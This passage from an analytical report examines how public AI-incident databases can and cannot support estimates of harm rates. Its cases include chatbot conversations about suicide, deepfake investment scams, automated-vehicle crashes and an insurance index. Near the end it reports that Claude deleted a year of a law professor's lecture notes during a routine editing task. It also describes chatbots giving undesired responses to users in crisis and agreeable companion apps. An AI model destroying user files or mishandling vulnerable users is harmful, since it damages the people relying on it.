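| 3 | Expert judgement | The data are too thin, but specialists can give a plausible range |
| 4 | None: the analyst abstains | The range covers more than a hundredfold difference, or the experts can't agree |

The final answer combines estimates of the trends in exposure and harm per use, and is only as reliable as the weaker estimate. A harm is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per use are rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. If the analyst can't establish the direction of either trend, the harm is "unclassifiable".

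### The chatbot estimate

The earlier estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, comes from this method. Mengesha and colleagues found no complete source, so they combined partial ones:

1. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 per cent were American, and ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. These figures imply that all chatbots together had about 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
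2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot, this gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI also published the results of tests on its models' answers. From these, the researchers estimated that 60 per cent of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October to December.

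| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with undesired responses | 60% | 33% |

Harmful conversations increased by about two-thirds, but the rate almost halved. On these figures the harm is mitigating.

The researchers allow for error by giving each estimate an uncertainty factor, 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of 2 means that the true figure has a 95 per cent chance of lying between half and double the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of possible values and classifies each set. The published weights are 58.6 per cent for mitigating, 31.6 per cent for unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent for escalating.

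The 58.6 per cent is a scaled-down figure, not the probability that the rate fell. Recalculating from the same inputs gives about an 82 per cent chance that the rate fell by more than roughly 5 per cent, and a 14 per cent chance that it rose by more than roughly 5 per cent. The method deliberately scales both figures down so that their sum equals the original difference between them, 68 per cent, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable".

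The weights also depend heavily on the uncertainty factors, which are rough judgements. With a factor of 3 for harm instead of 2, the weight for mitigating would drop to about 39 per cent. The published weights are too cautious in one respect, because the simulation treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the undesired share. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high by the same proportion and the rate would not change.

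### Does one company's data describe the market?

The boldest assumption is that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. OpenAI improved its models' answers in August and October 2025, and the estimate assumes that competitors made the same improvement in the same months. Competitors also matter more to the estimate each year because OpenAI's market share is shrinking.

A simple test is to vary the figures for the other chatbots. In the table, ChatGPT's assumed share of the relevant conversations is 75 per cent in 2024 and 65 per cent in 2025.

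| Undesired share at other companies | Whole market, 2024 | Whole market, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as ChatGPT | 60% | 33% |
| Stayed at 60% | 60% | 43% |
| Rose from 20% to 60% | 50% | 43% |
| Rose from 20% to 80% | 50% | 50% |

The overall rate falls in every case except the last, which assumes that the other chatbots become four times as bad in a single year. The estimate for competitors can therefore be far off without changing the direction of the trend, though the size of the fall would change.

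The estimate may not describe the people at greatest risk. Most of the publicized suicides involved teenagers, and many teenagers use companion services such as Character.AI. These services are designed to agree with their users, and they have far fewer users than ChatGPT. An average dominated by ChatGPT's adult users could fall while the rate for teenagers on companion apps rose. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing these groups separately.

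The level of 60 per cent is also doubtful. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, and a chatbot presumably handles ordinary ones better, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million may both be too high. OpenAI published nothing comparable for the models it offered before GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is a guess. Applying the 0.15 per cent to both years assumes that the proportion of users in crisis stayed constant while the number of users multiplied. All of these figures come from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in showing that its product has become safer.

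The method also misses changes within 2025, because it compares only whole periods. If the number of users grew steadily, the same inputs imply roughly 600,000 harmful conversations in July and about 130,000 in December. On these assumptions, harm fell sharply after July, even though it rose between the two years.

The incident databases contributed almost nothing to the estimate. In principle, a database sets a minimum, since there can't be fewer harms than people have reliably recorded, but a minimum of a few cases makes no difference to an estimate in the millions. The records were useful mainly for showing what kind of harm to ask about.

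### When the right answer is to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues decided that the data could not support an answer to two other questions. One was whether large financial companies were suffering more data breaches from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Verizon's yearly survey of breaches recorded 117 at large financial organisations in one year and 50 in the next, while its total for the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The number of attempted attacks, which is the exposure, is unknown.

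The other question was how many Americans police wrongly arrest after a facial-recognition error. AIID had six matching records for 2022 and six for 2024, but a language model estimated that six people were harmed in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in each year. Depending on the source, wrongful arrests stayed level or rose more than tenfold. Nobody publishes how often state and local police run facial-recognition searches.

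Declaring such questions unclassifiable is useful because it identifies the missing figure. Here, that figure is the number of searches, which a legislature could require police forces to publish.

### Correcting for false and missed records

When some evidence about errors exists, an analyst can adjust a count directly by rearranging the formula for N:

**E × h = (N − F) / (p × d)**

Investment scams that use deepfakes are a good test, because the FBI collects complaints from victims.

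The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. Only 4,400 of them mentioned AI, but 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. F could therefore be anywhere from 11,000 (73,000 − 62,000) to 68,600 (73,000 − 4,400). Surveys suggest that about one in 20 victims of mass-market fraud complains to a government agency or consumer body, so p is roughly 0.05. If each victim complains once, d is 1.

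| Complaints treated as deepfake scams | N − F | Estimated victims |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that mention AI | 4,400 | 88,000 |
| All of the cryptocurrency type | 62,000 | 1.24 million |

The two answers differ by a factor of 14, entirely because of F. Reading a random sample of complaints would narrow the gap. If investigators read 200 and found that 60 involved deepfakes, that would suggest about 21,900 such complaints and 440,000 victims, or roughly 340,000 to 530,000 victims allowing for sampling error. Investigators might still miss some deepfakes, because victims don't notice a good one.

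The value of p would remain the least reliable input. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017, before deepfake scams were common, and embarrassment might make these victims less likely to complain. If only one in 40 complained, every estimate would double. For most AI harms, no such survey exists.

### Correcting for late reports

Recent months usually look safer than they were, because some of their incidents have yet to be reported. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow a correction from disease surveillance called nowcasting. They measure the delay between each incident and its report, discard impossible or very long delays, and fit a curve to the rest. The curve predicts what share of reports should have arrived by now:

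**corrected count = count so far / share expected by now**

The reporting-delay curve for autonomous vehicles implies that half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, 74 per cent within 90 days and 82 per cent within 180. If the database holds three incidents from about 90 days ago, the corrected figure is 3 / 0.74, or about four. Deepfake incidents need much less correction because their median delay since 2021 has been one day.

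The correction assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. That assumption fails when an editor starts searching for old events, as Atherton did in 2026 when he looked for missed Balkan incidents. A curve fitted before those searches would not have predicted a batch of additions to 2024. Nowcasting also restores only the incidents that someone will eventually report, so if 95 per cent of harms never reach the database, even a perfect correction for delay leaves them out.

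### Estimating unseen harms from two databases

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the lake's fish. Epidemiologists apply this method, capture-recapture, to overlapping lists of patients. With n₁ events in one database, n₂ in another and m in both, the estimated total is

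**total ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m**

Suppose one database holds 100 harmful events and another holds 60, with 30 events in both. The second contains 30 per cent of the first one's events. If it also contains 30 per cent of all harmful events, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The databases hold 130 distinct events between them, so 70 would be missing from both.

The method works only if an event's presence in one database makes it no more likely to be in the other. AIID and AIM don't meet this condition because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, they probably draw on many of the same sources. Suppose 1,000 harms occur and newspapers cover 100. AIID records 80 of those and AIM records 60, with 48 in both. The formula gives (80 × 60) / 48 = 100, which is the number of harms the newspapers covered rather than the 1,000 that occurred.

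Missed matches distort the estimate in the opposite direction. If researchers recognised only 36 of the 48 shared events because the others had unfamiliar titles in AIM, the estimate would rise to 133. The estimate is also less stable when the counts are small. After the removal of duplicates and composites, AIID had six individual cases of chatbot-related self-harm for 2025 and AIM had three. If all three were also in AIID, the estimated total would be six. With only one shared case it would be 18, and with none the formula would give no estimate.

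A better pair would be a news database and a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as hospital files or a company's internal logs. Even then, the most serious cases would be more likely to appear in both, which would make the estimate too low.

### Crash reports and mileage

Risk is much easier to estimate when reports are compulsory and use is measured, as with automated vehicles. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. These include crashes in which someone is taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is hit, or the damage reaches a specified amount. Companies must report them whether or not the driving system was at fault.

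Mengesha and colleagues compared these reports with estimates of the distance driven.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 times |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3 times |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | 0.58 times |

Crashes per mile fell by about 40 per cent, although someone who saw only the first row would conclude that automated driving had become almost twice as dangerous. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91 per cent.

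The crash figures may count some crashes more than once. NHTSA warns that two companies may report the same crash, and that new information can lead to another report. Duplicate reports would reverse the result only if each crash had produced about 1.7 times as many reports in 2024 as in 2025. A change in the reporting rules would be harder to correct for. NHTSA has amended its order since 2021, so anyone extending the comparison has to check that the same kinds of crash count in every year.

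The mileage figure is less reliable than the crash count. An industry association publishes cumulative mileage, but its totals stop in May 2025. To cover the rest of the year, the researchers divided the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, by Waymo's estimated share of the industry. They estimated that share by averaging Waymo's share of all miles driven by May 2025 (49 per cent) and its share of the crash reports (68 per cent). The share of crash reports is a questionable stand-in for mileage, because it assumes that Waymo's cars crash exactly as often per mile as everyone else's. Using 68 per cent alone gives about 7.5 crashes per million miles in 2025, and using 49 per cent alone gives about 4.4. The rate falls either way, by between a fifth and a half.

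California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report both their collisions and their mileage. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check AIID. From January 2019 to February 2025, AIID never had more than four autonomous-vehicle incidents in a month, while California had as many as 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Shifting AIID's figures by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

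The researchers then used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of labels agreed in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). AIID was least reliable at the most important time, after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023. Cruise's collisions in California fell almost to zero, but the number of incidents in AIID rose because of the press coverage.

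Dividing AIID's count by mileage doesn't make it a reliable estimate of risk. The paper calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles and calls this comparable to the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers, about 2.1. The similarity is a coincidence, because the incidents come from several states and include near misses, while the miles come only from California, and AIID lacks most of the collisions that companies reported there. The researchers themselves urge caution about the comparison.

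### An index for insurers

Insurers would like an equivalent of crashes per mile for all advanced AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to build one from public data for 2023 to 2025. It takes four series of incidents, including AIID's records of generative and frontier AI, and scales each to start at 1 in 2023. It then averages them and compares the result with an index of usage. The paper aims to find out whether incidents are growing faster or slower than use, and doesn't claim to measure the rate of either.

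Averages of this kind are sensitive to a single fast-growing series. If three series double and the fourth grows thirtyfold from a tiny base, the average increase is ninefold, even though three of the four series only doubled. The paper therefore recalculates the index without one series, and then without two. This shows whether a single source accounts for the result, but it can't remove a bias that all the sources share.

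The two opposing biases mentioned earlier, growing interest in AI and growing familiarity with its failures, are of this kind, and they would cancel out only by luck. If interest doubled the chance of a report and familiarity then cut it by two-thirds, the index would show only 67 per cent of the true growth in incidents. According to the paper, familiarity probably has the larger effect, which would make AI look safer than it is.

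Past rates may also be a poor guide to future losses. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025, and the length of the tasks that agents can finish alone is doubling about every four months. The paper therefore recommends that insurers set prices partly from tests of each customer's system, pool their claims in a shared database, and work with AI developers to track how much customers use AI. Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so pooled claims would come with at least a rough measure of exposure.

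### What a count can support

The missing quantities matter for some claims and not for others.

| Claim | Do public incident records support it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| This kind of harm happens | Yes | One record with good evidence |
| It can happen in this way | Often | Evidence of the cause, not only of AI's involvement |
| It has happened at least this many times | Yes, after cleaning | Removal of duplicates, composites and false attributions |
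| It happens this often | No | Exposure and inclusion probability |
| It is more common than another harm | No | Similar inclusion probabilities, or a correction for the difference |
| It is becoming more common | Rarely | Stable coverage and counting rules; exposure too, if the claim is about harm per use |

In November 2026, AIM recorded that Claude had deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task. The professor recovered the files. This one record is reason enough to back up important documents before giving an AI agent access to them.

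Records can also help specialists work out when a technology's use changed. Abraham and colleagues read AIID's reports on autonomous vehicles without consulting California's data, and identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. The last two matched important shifts in the official collision figures. This was an easy test because the researchers already knew the industry's history, but the same database had failed as a monthly count.

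Lower bounds are the most useful numbers that the databases provide, though some are too low to mean much. Booth cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour in early 2026, or about 160,000 a day. A database that recorded the whole episode as one incident would give a lower bound of one.
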